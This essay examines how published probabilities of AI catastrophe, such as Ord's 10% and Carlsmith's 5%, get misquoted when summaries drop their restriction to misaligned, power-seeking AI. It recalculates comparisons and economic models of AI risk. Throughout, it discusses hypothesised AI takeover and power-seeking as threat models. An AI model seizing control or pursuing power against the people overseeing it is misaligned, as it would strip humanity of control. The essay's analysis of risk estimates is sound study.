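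In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both people worried about AI and sceptics about a wider range of outcomes. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. For a broad set of serious harms over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The second question changed both the outcome and the period, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the smaller gap. But people who seem to disagree enormously about "AI risk" can be fairly close on a wider version of it.

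### The 14% for catastrophe

The organisers also put a Carlsmith figure in the row for AI catastrophe. His report has no estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity, so they multiplied the probabilities of his first four premises:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

They put this at about 14% and explain the calculation in a footnote that quotes all four premises. Premise 4 covers misaligned systems that together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. A failure of banking software could easily do that much damage without killing anyone, whereas the death of more than 10% of humanity would mean over 800 million deaths.

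A disaster that killed 800 million people would cost more than a trillion dollars, so the 14% is an upper limit on the chance that Carlsmith's premises lead to one by 2070. That chance could be far lower. His 5% isn't a lower limit, because humanity could permanently lose power without 10% of people dying.

The 14% therefore covers too broad a range of outcomes for its row. It also covers too narrow a range of causes, because premise 4 excludes misuse and the tournament's question includes it. The figure happens to be close to the AI experts' median of 12%, so a reader could think that Carlsmith and the experts agree about AI catastrophe, although the two figures estimate different things.

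### Whether Ord and Carlsmith influenced the forecasts

The organisers cited both estimates in the background material for the AI questions, so participants had seen them before answering. One participant, who had put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, later wrote that many others may have anchored on Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure because they saw these as the "doomer" estimates and feared that any higher number would look even crazier.

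If that happened, forecasters used estimates that mostly leave out misuse as an upper limit when answering a question that includes it. A forecaster who took 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view of AI extinction would have had no room to add the risk of misuse by terrorists or generals. The comparison in the table would also be partly circular, because the tournament's forecasts would depend partly on the numbers beside them.

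But this is one person's guess about other people's motives, and that person had ignored the supposed ceiling. The superforecasters' median is 26 times lower than Ord's figure, so a ceiling of 10% can't have constrained most of them. Anchoring could also have raised estimates. According to another reader, the background material listed seven earlier estimates, of which four were exactly 5% and the lowest was 0.05%. A sceptic who would otherwise have said one in a million might have felt foolish giving a number so far below all of them. That reader suspected that the list had influenced the experts' median of 3%.

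A third participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of the group had copied Carlsmith's method using their own probabilities. Anyone who multiplied the probabilities of all six premises and entered the result would have answered Carlsmith's question instead of the tournament's, because that figure leaves out misuse and includes takeovers with survivors.

An experiment the organisers ran with members of the public gives firmer evidence that presentation can change such estimates. When people answered as a percentage, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. When they answered as odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. Since the organisers changed both the format and the examples, it is hard to know which had the larger effect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement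 asked whether the well-known percentages for AI extinction could be an artefact of asking for percentages.

A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible because many of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that with a gap of six orders of magnitude, even a much weaker effect could still be very large. This seems right, and leaving out misuse is a modest error next to an effect of that size. The experiment shows that a very small probability from someone with no settled view may depend more on the form of the question than on any belief about AI. However, its subjects were not forecasters, and it doesn't show that anyone anchored on Ord or Carlsmith.

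Estimates also depend on who is asked. McCaslin and colleagues put the tournament's extinction question to 21 experts, using the same definitions, so the scope was identical. Thirteen gave more than 10%, which puts the median above 10%, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts. The researchers found their experts mainly through their funders and their own contacts, and they do not claim that the sample was representative. The tournament's sample was also unusual, in that about 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end.

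### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's own premises

Asking superforecasters Carlsmith's question is a better way to find out whether they disagree with him. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, did this in 2023, and Carlsmith presented the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters reviewed his report and gave probabilities for its premises. They also answered three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about the chance of existential catastrophe from "out-of-control AGI".

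This kept the causes, outcome and date the same as in Carlsmith's report. If a superforecaster's six probabilities multiply to 1%, the difference from Carlsmith's 5% is a real disagreement about misaligned, power-seeking AI, and comparing their probabilities for each premise shows where they disagree. The superforecaster might doubt that people will build such systems by 2070, or might expect them to be built but think that people will regain control after the first trillion dollars of damage. Comparing the 5% with the tournament's 0.38% can't distinguish between these two views.

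The exercise has two drawbacks. First, people who have just read a long report by an author who puts the risk at 5% are at least as likely to anchor on that figure as people who saw it in a list of seven estimates. Second, the exercise doesn't cover misuse. The extra question about out-of-control AGI doesn't cover it either, because a dictator's obedient AI is under control. Anyone who quoted these results as the superforecasters' view of "AI risk" would be repeating the mistake people make with Carlsmith's own figure.

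### How the forecasts have held up

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI progress, including benchmark results, as well as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

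One early forecasting error was about the cost of training AI. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train.

People who expected slower progress presumably also underestimated the chance of dangerous AI existing this century, which would make their extinction forecasts too low. Correcting for this would raise both the misuse and misalignment parts, since AI-assisted terrorism requires a capable model just as a takeover does, so the tournament's figures would be no easier to compare with Ord's or Carlsmith's. The check also doesn't show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better forecast. The two groups did about equally well overall, and someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about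 whether it will kill everyone.

A more recent Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), has almost the same wording as the tournament's. Together, 76 forecasters have given this outcome a 2% chance. The title doesn't mention misalignment either, so this figure is more comparable to the tournament's 0.38% and 3% than Ord's or Carlsmith's is.

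## Summaries, lists and press reports: how the figures are quoted

Most people who know Ord's or Carlsmith's number have probably seen it in a summary, not in the original book or report. Summaries can easily omit that the number covers only misaligned AI. Ord conveys this restriction with a single word, "unaligned". The abstract of Carlsmith's report gives a 5% chance of "an existential catastrophe of this kind", where "this kind" refers to the six premises in the previous sentence. Anyone who quotes the 5% without the premises has to replace "of this kind", and the shortest replacement, "from AI", drops the restriction.

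### Carlsmith's figure in summaries

One summary of the report, on an effective altruism forum, opens by giving advanced AI "a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070". The author then goes through all six premises accurately and multiplies six probabilities of their own:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 0.14

The author correctly describes this 14% as the risk from "misaligned, power-seeking AI". Further down, a chart showing the product of six randomly picked probabilities is titled "Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070". The author clearly understood what the number covered, but a reader who sees only the opening or the chart, which both use the wrong label, would not.

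A philosophy paper about AI risk makes a similar slip in its introduction, which says that Carlsmith "estimates that an AI catastrophe is >10% likely by 2070". The sentence is less misleading in context, because the next section is about power-seeking and a footnote refers readers to other work on biochemical misuse. But someone who quotes the sentence in another paper will probably leave out the footnote.

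Ryan Carey's 2021 comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which put Carlsmith and three other sources at about 3%, combined figures for quite different things:

- Carlsmith's 5% is for misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070.
- The 1% to 10% from 80,000 Hours in 2017 is for a "severe, even existential" catastrophe within 100 years.
- A 2008 survey gave 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100.
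- The fourth source is a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The only figure from it that anyone quotes in the thread is a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI arrives within 20 years. That is a forecast of when AI will become powerful, and says nothing about how dangerous it will be.

None of these figures is 3%, which is presumably a rough midpoint. Carey suggested two reasons why AI safety researchers gave estimates about ten times as high: people and organisations give low numbers to protect their credibility, and people who choose to work on safety are unusually worried to begin with. Both may be right, but the two groups of numbers measure different risks, so some of the gap may not be due to bias.

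Others have quoted Carlsmith correctly. Rob Bensinger criticised the 5% in the same thread but quoted Carlsmith's full wording, "existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070", and mentioned the extra percentage point or two. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) gives both the 5% and the later figure of above 10% in a section about power-seeking AI. It also reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe at between 0.00002% and more than 77%.

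### Ord's figure in summaries

Leaving "unaligned" out of Ord's estimate is a smaller mistake than leaving out Carlsmith's limit on scope, because Ord's meaning is uncertain and his 2020 figures imply that total AI risk is at most about 17%.

An AI-generated abstract of the 2020 interview by Wiblin and colleagues describes Ord's 10% estimate as the risk of "human control loss", which is arguably clearer than Ord's own label. But it wrongly describes his total estimate of 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction "due to reckless behavior". Ord meant the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

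Forum readers have caught the confusion between extinction and existential catastrophe at least twice. In one case, a reader corrected the mistake in a note that the author had labelled "Clarification". The tournament organisers likewise noted the difference in outcome in their footnotes, but not the difference in causes. People in the field may have learned to check which outcome an estimate covers, but not yet which causes.

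Carlsmith himself quoted Ord loosely. In the 2021 thread he listed, off the top of his head, the public estimates he remembered best, including "Ord (2020) at 10% by 2100". That ends Ord's period twenty years early and leaves out the word "unaligned". The difference hardly affected the point of his quick reply, and most of these errors probably start this way.

The table collects quotations of the two figures, including some from earlier sections.

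| Who quotes it | Figure | Description of the risk | Keeps the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 comment | Carlsmith's 5% | "misaligned, power-seeking AI" | Yes |
| Carey, 2021 comment | Carlsmith's 5% | "AI risk" | No |
| Soares, comments on the report | Carlsmith's 5% | "catastrophic risk from AI" | No |
| Forum summary | Carlsmith's 5% | Advanced AI "causing an existential catastrophe" | No |
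| Tournament organisers | Carlsmith's 5% | Existential catastrophe | No |
| Philosophy paper | Carlsmith's over 10% | "an AI catastrophe" | No |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Carlsmith's 5% and over 10% | Power-seeking AI | Yes |
| Tournament organisers | Ord's 10% | "unaligned artificial intelligence" | Yes |
| AI-generated abstract | Ord's 10% | "human control loss" | Yes |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Ord's 10% | Extinction from transformative AI | No |
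| Wiblin, 2025 interview | Ord's 10% | Loss of future value "due to AI" | No |

Seven of the eleven examples omit the restriction to misaligned AI. The examples weren't chosen at random, and misquotations are more likely to be noticed than accurate quotations, so the count shows that the mistake happens but not how often. Experts make it too, including Soares, who works on AI risk professionally, and Wiblin, who has interviewed Ord about the subject more than once. They were addressing audiences that mostly worry about misaligned AI and often use "AI risk" to mean the risk from it. The number misleads people who don't use the term that way.

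### A table of p(doom)s

A popular online encyclopedia's table of p(doom) estimates listed 39 people on 5 December 2026. The accompanying article defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI, which is close to total AI risk. It also warns that the predictions refer to different outcomes.

Thirteen of the entries have a note explaining the number. These six entries cover quite different things:

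| Person | Listed figure | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | Unaligned AI, within a hundred years of 2020 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | The range of reasonable odds on AI takeover, if transformative AI comes very soon |
| William MacAskill | 1–10% | "Existential risk from AI", in reply to a question about misaligned takeover |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
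| Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks | 20% | A catastrophic result, whether AI or people turn the technology against humanity |
| Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist | 5–50% | Any way in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes |

Ord's entry has no note, so nothing in the table indicates that he was writing about unaligned AI. The table cites a news article from October 2023, with a headline about whether there is really a 1 in 6 chance of "human extinction this century", and uses that article's date. A reader would reasonably conclude that Ord had given a 10% chance of doom from AI in late 2023, but the figure came from a book published three years earlier.

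The numbers in Karnofsky's entry are his thresholds for overconfidence, not his own estimate. In a 2022 essay, he considered what would happen if people developed transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about whether AI would take over in that case, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. His own estimate could have been anywhere between the two. The note quotes the passage, so a careful reader of the table can work this out, but someone who copies the numbers into a chart could easily omit the note.

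MacAskill's figure is a harder case because he evidently used the same number for existential risk from AI and for AI takeover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked him whether misaligned AI trying to take over was a serious problem. MacAskill replied that he was at the optimistic end, at 1% to 10%, and called this his "chance of existential risk from AI". The table follows his words exactly. But later in the same answer he said AI takeover was somewhat less important on his view "because it's only 10% rather than 70%".

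Other things he has said also favour the narrow reading. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put misaligned takeover at around 3% this century, well inside the range he gave Wiblin, and attributed most of the risk humanity faces to other scenarios. Later in the interview he said that the risk of a small group of people seizing power was "in the same ballpark of importance" as misaligned takeover. Importance can depend on how much people can do about a problem as well as on its probability, but if he thinks the two risks are close to equally likely, his estimate of total AI risk must be well above his figure for takeover alone. He didn't specify that the figure covered only takeover, so even an accurate transcript would omit that limit.

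Bengio's 20% clearly includes misuse. According to the note, he based it on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that "AI or humans themselves" would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two alone would give more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate, perhaps the possibility that humanity would survive such an attack and recover.

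Aaronson's range of 5% to 50% is wide because, as he put it, the answer depends on the definition of doom. Karnofsky's range covers the views he considers reasonable, and MacAskill's seems to reflect ordinary uncertainty about one risk. A reader who took the midpoint of each range would therefore be averaging over different things.

The table presents some estimates well. Hinton's entry gives both of his numbers and correctly labels the lower one "all-things-considered". Christiano's entry gives 50%, with a note that explains which outcome he meant and lists his lower figures for takeover and extinction. Notes like these fix most of the problem. One for Ord would need only the word "unaligned" and the date 2020.

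### Broad figures read as extinction

People have made the opposite mistake with Christiano's 50%, taking a broad estimate for a narrower one. On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, he estimated a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die.

Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported both figures accurately for Fortune. The headline gives the lower range as the chance of a takeover with many or most "humans dead", and the article quotes the 50-50 figure separately.

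The Independent used the larger number on the same day. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, kept Christiano's word "doom" in the headline, but explained it in the first lines as a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". The article also quotes him as saying that many things "may feel like AI problems" because they happen very shortly after people build AI, which suggests he meant something broader. A war over some new weapon would be an example. The article omits the 10% to 20% figure, so readers couldn't tell from it that he considered a deadly takeover much less likely than doom in general.

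Christiano had published his breakdown of the different outcomes on 27 April, six days before both articles came out.

The setting of the podcast may have contributed. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that the hosts had raised an "Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", and Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that AI will kill everyone. Anyone who heard Christiano's 50% as an answer about that scenario would naturally take it for the chance of extinction, and TechRadar described it as about a 50% chance of "the doom of humankind". His number covered much more than the question seemed to ask about. MacAskill's interview had the opposite mismatch, since he was answering a narrow question and gave his number a broad name.

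The figure came up again in April 2024, when the US government's AI Safety Institute appointed Christiano. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quoted a report by the technology site Ars Technica, which said he was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development "could end in 'doom'". The quotation marks around "doom" at least show that the word needs explaining. Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) changed this to a 50% chance that AI "will wipe out humanity". Christiano had published a 20% chance that most humans would die. Extinction can't be more likely than that, so Fudzilla's figure was at least two and a half times too high.

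Descriptions of Amodei's range have changed similarly within a single news organisation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave 10% to 25% as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In September 2025, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published a year later, gave 10% to 25% again, but for "a catastrophic outcome". Amodei may have used stronger language before the 2024 article. But if he meant the same thing throughout, "destroy humanity" is too specific, because things could go really badly without permanently destroying anyone's future, let alone killing everyone.

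The later Axios article does warn readers that doom is "in the eye of the beholder", with some people meaning literal extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. It then lists several people's figures without saying which meaning each had in mind. In its report on the panic of September 2026, Axios called doom "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", including bad actors who weaponise AI as well as systems that escape control. That article also printed Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which he gave for human extinction within a decade, near Amodei's 25% for things going badly. Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, so readers could easily have taken the two numbers for a disagreement between colleagues. The numbers are compatible, because someone could give over 10% to extinction within ten years and 25% to things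 going really badly at any time.

The same week, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) included Christiano among those pioneers. It quoted him on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", followed by "Most people could die". This prediction is frightening, but it falls short of extinction. Axios' longer quotation also shows that it was conditional on people building superintelligence "without more robust alignment". The headline is defensible, since Christiano was supporting someone who had warned of extinction, but a reader would still come away thinking that he had predicted extinction himself.

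In ordinary English, "doom" suggests death, so the word encourages readers to think of extinction. But many people who give a p(doom) would also include a world where everyone survives but without freedom.

### How 80,000 Hours' 10% disappeared

80,000 Hours published a broad estimate of AI risk and later replaced it with an article on a narrower subject. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Benjamin Hilton (2022) put the risk of an existential catastrophe "caused by artificial intelligence" within 100 years at around 10%. He called this an overall guess based on other people's estimates, and noted that some experts gave as little as 0.5% and others much more than 50%.

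Both the wording and the article cover AI catastrophes of every kind. Hilton mentioned that harm could be deliberate as well as accidental, for example if AI worsened conflicts between countries. One section covered risks that would remain even if people found a way to avoid power-seeking, such as stronger totalitarian regimes and new dangerous technologies.

But most of the argument was about power-seeking AI "as set out by Joe Carlsmith", which Hilton considered the biggest issue. A quick reader could have remembered Carlsmith's argument and the 10% probability, and assumed that the argument supported the number. The 10% may also have rested partly on narrower evidence than its broad label suggested, if the estimates behind it included figures for misalignment alone.

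A reader asked who could possibly believe in a risk "much higher than 50%". One reply named Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger, both at about 80%. Four years later, in 2026, Hubinger's public figure was "over 10%", which is how the online table lists him. The difference is not evidence that he changed his mind, because the 2026 figure is a minimum, applies only to the next decade and counts only extinction, while the 80% came secondhand with no stated scope.

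In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's article with its article on power-seeking AI. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explained that the old article had highlighted misaligned power-seeking as the main concern "but didn't focus entirely on it". The new article focuses entirely on that risk and refers readers to other articles for the other major AI risks.

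The new article no longer gives an estimate from 80,000 Hours itself. In the section on likelihood, the organisation says it feels "very uncertain", but argues that even a 1% chance of something like extinction would be worth taking very seriously. It thought the risk had probably risen, because faster progress in AI left less time to solve the problems.

In its section on the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours lists other people's estimates instead of giving its own. Some of these estimates are for a different question, but those from Carlsmith and his reviewers are for exactly this one, as are the results of the 2023 exercise in which superforecasters considered his argument. The superforecasters' median was initially 0.3% by 2070, and the group's combined forecast rose to 1% after they worked as a team and debated the arguments.

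The other figures in the list are broader. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, and forecasts from the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3% and 0.38%. Neither source limits the cause to misaligned AI. The article therefore quotes Carlsmith's narrow figure correctly but then uses broad figures as evidence about the narrow risk, the reverse of the usual mistake. The superforecasters' figures of 0.3% and 0.38% are similar, but the first is for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and the second is for extinction from any kind of AI catastrophe by 2100.

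Replacing the article also makes the old estimate harder to interpret. Many readers will remember that 80,000 Hours once put the risk at about 10%. If they look for the source and find the current article, they could easily conclude that the 10% was for power-seeking AI, but Hilton's estimate was for existential catastrophe from AI in general.

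## Recalculation: what the mistake does to comparisons

Mistaking a misalignment-only estimate for total AI risk does the most damage when people compare the estimate with another number. The mistake can lead readers to rank two people's estimates in the wrong order, misjudge how AI compares with other dangers, or think someone has changed their mind when they haven't.

### Two people

In an invented example, A gives misaligned takeover a 10% chance and other AI catastrophes a separate 5%. B gives 12% for total AI risk, including 4 percentage points for takeover.

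| | Takeover | Other routes | Total AI risk | Figure in a list of p(doom)s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

A's total is 3 points higher than B's, and A's takeover figure is 6 points higher, but the list makes B look more worried. A reader who asked B why alignment seems so hard would be questioning the more optimistic of the two.

The list puts A's and B's totals in the wrong order only if B's total falls between A's takeover figure and A's total, which here means between 10% and 15%. Ord's 2020 total for AI was somewhere between 10% and about 17%, so he belongs below Yoshua Bengio, at 20%, but could belong above or below Vitalik Buterin, at 12%.

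### Two hazards

Ord gave unaligned AI 10% and engineered pandemics 1 in 30, a ratio of 3. Some of those pandemics might begin with a person using AI to design the pathogen. Ord hasn't said how many, but suppose it is half. Moving that half to the AI row gives:

(10% + 1.67%) ÷ 1.67% = 7

The ratio more than doubles, although nobody has changed their mind about how likely anything is. Most of the change comes from the smaller pandemic figure, since the AI figure rises by only a sixth. Other invented shares give very different ratios:

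| Share of pandemic risk moved to AI | AI | Engineered pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| A quarter | 10.8% | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| Half | 11.7% | 1.7% | 7 |
| Three quarters | 12.5% | 0.8% | 15 |

A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic preparedness may want to count AI-designed plagues in both rows, because a vaccine works no matter who or what designed the virus. If half the pandemics are counted in both rows, the ratio is 3.5. It would be a mistake to cut vaccine spending because the ratio had "risen" to 7.

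When people add up the risks from different hazards, they need categories that don't overlap, so a narrow AI figure can be the right one. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get at least a 17% chance, over a century, of an event that kills 5 billion people or more. Suppose again that half the pandemic risk involves AI. Moving that half from the pandemic figure to the AI figure would give a total of 17.2%, but adding it to the AI figure without subtracting it from the pandemic figure would give 18.4%.

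The outcome is a bigger problem for Shulman and Thornley's calculation than the causes. Ord's 10% includes takeovers that leave people alive, but they use it for an event that kills billions. If only half of that 10% involved that many deaths, another invented share, the 17% would fall to 12.5%. Their estimate of the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade would fall from about 1% to about 0.7%. They note that their conclusions often need only the risks to exceed "some low value", so the correction probably wouldn't change much.

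### One person at two dates

A researcher might tell a journalist in 2024 that takeover has a 10% chance, and in 2026 that total AI risk is 15%. If the researcher put the risk from other routes at 5% all along, their estimates haven't changed. A journalist could still report that the researcher's p(doom) had risen by half.

Mixing the two figures can also hide a real change. Suppose the researcher's takeover figure had fallen from 10% in 2024 to 6% in 2026, while other routes stayed at 5%. The total would have fallen from 15% to 11%. Someone who compared the 2024 takeover figure with the 2026 total would see a rise from 10% to 11% and think the researcher had become slightly more worried.

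Paul Christiano's published figures could cause a similar misunderstanding. In spring 2023 he gave about 50% to humanity ruining its future soon after building powerful AI, and 22% to AI takeover. In November 2026 he put the risk of takeover near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. His figure for takeover more than doubled and now covers only three years, but a reader who remembers "Christiano, 50%" from both years would see no change. The 2026 figure is also conditional, unlike the 2023 one, so it is hard to say how much more worried he has become.

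### An average of many people

Suppose three people have the same estimates of 4% for extinction from AI, 10% for misaligned takeover and 15% for total AI risk. When asked for a p(doom), the first says 4%, the second 10% and the third 15%.

The average is 9.7%, but none of them assigns a probability of 9.7% to any event. They also seem to disagree by a factor of almost four. If a fourth person with the same beliefs joins them and says 15%, the average rises to 11%. The median also rises, from 10% to 12.5%.

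Averaging estimates is fine when everybody answers the same question about the same event. A list compiled from interviews, books and podcasts doesn't meet that condition, and adding more people to it won't fix that.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

Economists have built models to decide whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, and a narrow estimate might distort the answers. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that makes everyone much richer but might kill them all. The abstract of the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), describes the danger as a superintelligence misaligned with human values.

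In the simpler of the working paper's two models, using the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under "log utility", each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so the left side rises slowly.

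Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he calls "completely made up". With log utility and a 1% risk, the right side is 10. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a 2% risk, the right side is 5, so society should stop immediately.

Since Jones invented these risks, misreading Ord or Carlsmith can't have affected them. But scope matters a great deal to anyone who puts their own estimate into the model. Suppose the 1% covers only misalignment, and misuse adds to it. The same formula gives:

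| Yearly risk of extinction from AI | Best time to keep using it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 years |
| 1.25% | 20 years |
| 1.5% | About 7 years |
| 1.67% or more | None |

Adding a quarter to the risk halves the time. This model covers only extinction, so some outcomes included in a total risk estimate don't belong in it. A permanent dictatorship in which everyone survives, for example, would have to be counted separately.

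In his other model, Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking instead of choosing a probability. The AI carries a single risk of extinction when people adopt it. If growth rises to 10% and life expectancy stays the same, the cutoff is 35% with almost log utility. It drops to 4.9% or 1.9% if the value of extra consumption falls faster (a "risk aversion" of 2 or 3). If the AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the three cutoffs become 57%, 29% and 26.5%.

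Choosing between someone's narrow and broad figures changes the decision only when the cutoff falls between them. The blogger gave misaligned AI 2.6% and all AI catastrophes about 10%. With a cutoff of 4.9%, the blogger would go ahead on the narrow figure and stop on the broad one. Cutoffs of 26.5%, 29% and 35% all fall between Christiano's 2023 figures of 22% (narrow) and 46% (broad). These examples are only illustrations, because both people included outcomes with survivors.

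Ord's 10% first needs a different correction before it can be compared with Jones's cutoffs. The cutoffs are for a society that can already use the AI, while Ord's figure includes a 50% chance that nobody builds anything more intelligent than humanity. His estimate if somebody does build it is 20%, which is double the original figure. Going from misaligned takeover risk to total AI risk could multiply his figure by at most 1.67.

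### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a wider scope that includes both the danger from superintelligence itself and "bad actors", who might use a data centre full of AI biochemists to invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction over roughly the next decade if nobody spends anything to prevent it. His baseline gives no weight to future generations.

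| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 1% can justify an enormous budget without counting misuse, and doubling the risk to 2% raises the best budget by less than half. Which risks are counted matters much more when the estimates are low. A hypothetical person who puts the risk from misalignment at 0.1% and from misuse at 0.4% would spend nothing based on misalignment alone, but 8.3% of GDP based on the total.

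This assumes that the money can reduce both risks. In Jones's equation, the best budget depends on the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that spending could remove. His baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, which gives 0.5%. Suppose including misuse raises the total risk to 2%, but all the money goes to alignment research that does nothing about misuse. Only a quarter of the total is now removable, so the product is still 0.5% and the best budget is still 15.8%. The misalignment-only estimate is therefore the right one for a decision about alignment research, and substituting the total would justify spending too much.

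### A formula that requires takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, defines doom in a way that leaves out misuse:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, and p₃ that it is misaligned when it does. p₄ is the chance that an AI that starts out aligned can't correct its aims when they turn out to be wrong. Both parts of the formula include p₂, so the formula gives a risk of zero if AI never takes over, even if a dictator has obedient AI. Growiec and Prettner say in their introduction that they ignore accidents and misuse, and that the total risk is therefore greater.

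Growiec and Prettner then choose values for the four probabilities that roughly reproduce well-known people's p(doom)s, taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. To match Bengio's 20%, they set all four to 50% and get 19%. But Bengio's figure allows for people turning AI against humanity, which the formula can't represent. They also match the superforecasters' 0.38%, although the tournament's question included misuse. Growiec and Prettner say the values are only their own illustrations. If they were serious estimates, they would overstate the risk of takeover.

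Their main results don't use these p(doom)s either. Like Jones, they calculate the highest risk worth taking. Their main example uses their preferred risk aversion of 1.5 and assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that people discount the future by 3% a year. On those assumptions, society should develop the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's own table shows that this is a slip.) With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the cutoff is 45%.

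With a risk aversion of 1.5, no combination of growth and discount rates in the paper gives a cutoff much above 0.3%. Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10% are already far above that, so adding misuse to them doesn't change the answer. With log utility, the cutoffs run from 5.5% to 91%, and the answer can depend on whether an estimate covers only takeover or all AI risk. For example, if growth is 10% and the discount rate is 5%, the cutoff is 12.9%. If the invented figures for A and B are treated as risks of immediate extinction, A would go ahead on the takeover figure of 10% but refuse on the total of 15%, while B would go ahead on a total of 12%. Anyone who saw only the list would think both were in favour.

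Misuse could also change the answer at a risk aversion of 1.5 for someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely. The paper treats AI-designed pathogens as part of the background risk of extinction. Its results hold only if developing AI leaves that risk unchanged, and Growiec and Prettner admit that AI might raise it. They separately consider a continuing risk that grows with the economy and then levels off. On the assumptions of their main example, society should refuse the AI if that risk would level off above about 0.009% a year, or one in 11,000. They have in mind an AI that doesn't control the side effects of growth, but a similar yearly risk from AI-assisted terrorists would count against the AI in much the same way, so even someone with no fear of misalignment might refuse to build it.

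Politicians have begun to use this research. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the politician Andrew Leigh, draws on Jones and on Growiec and Prettner to argue for more spending on prevention. It gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, which it describes as "No survivors, no recovery", but Ord's figure also covers catastrophes that people survive. The argument for more spending needs only "a modest probability of catastrophe", so it would still hold if the figure were corrected.

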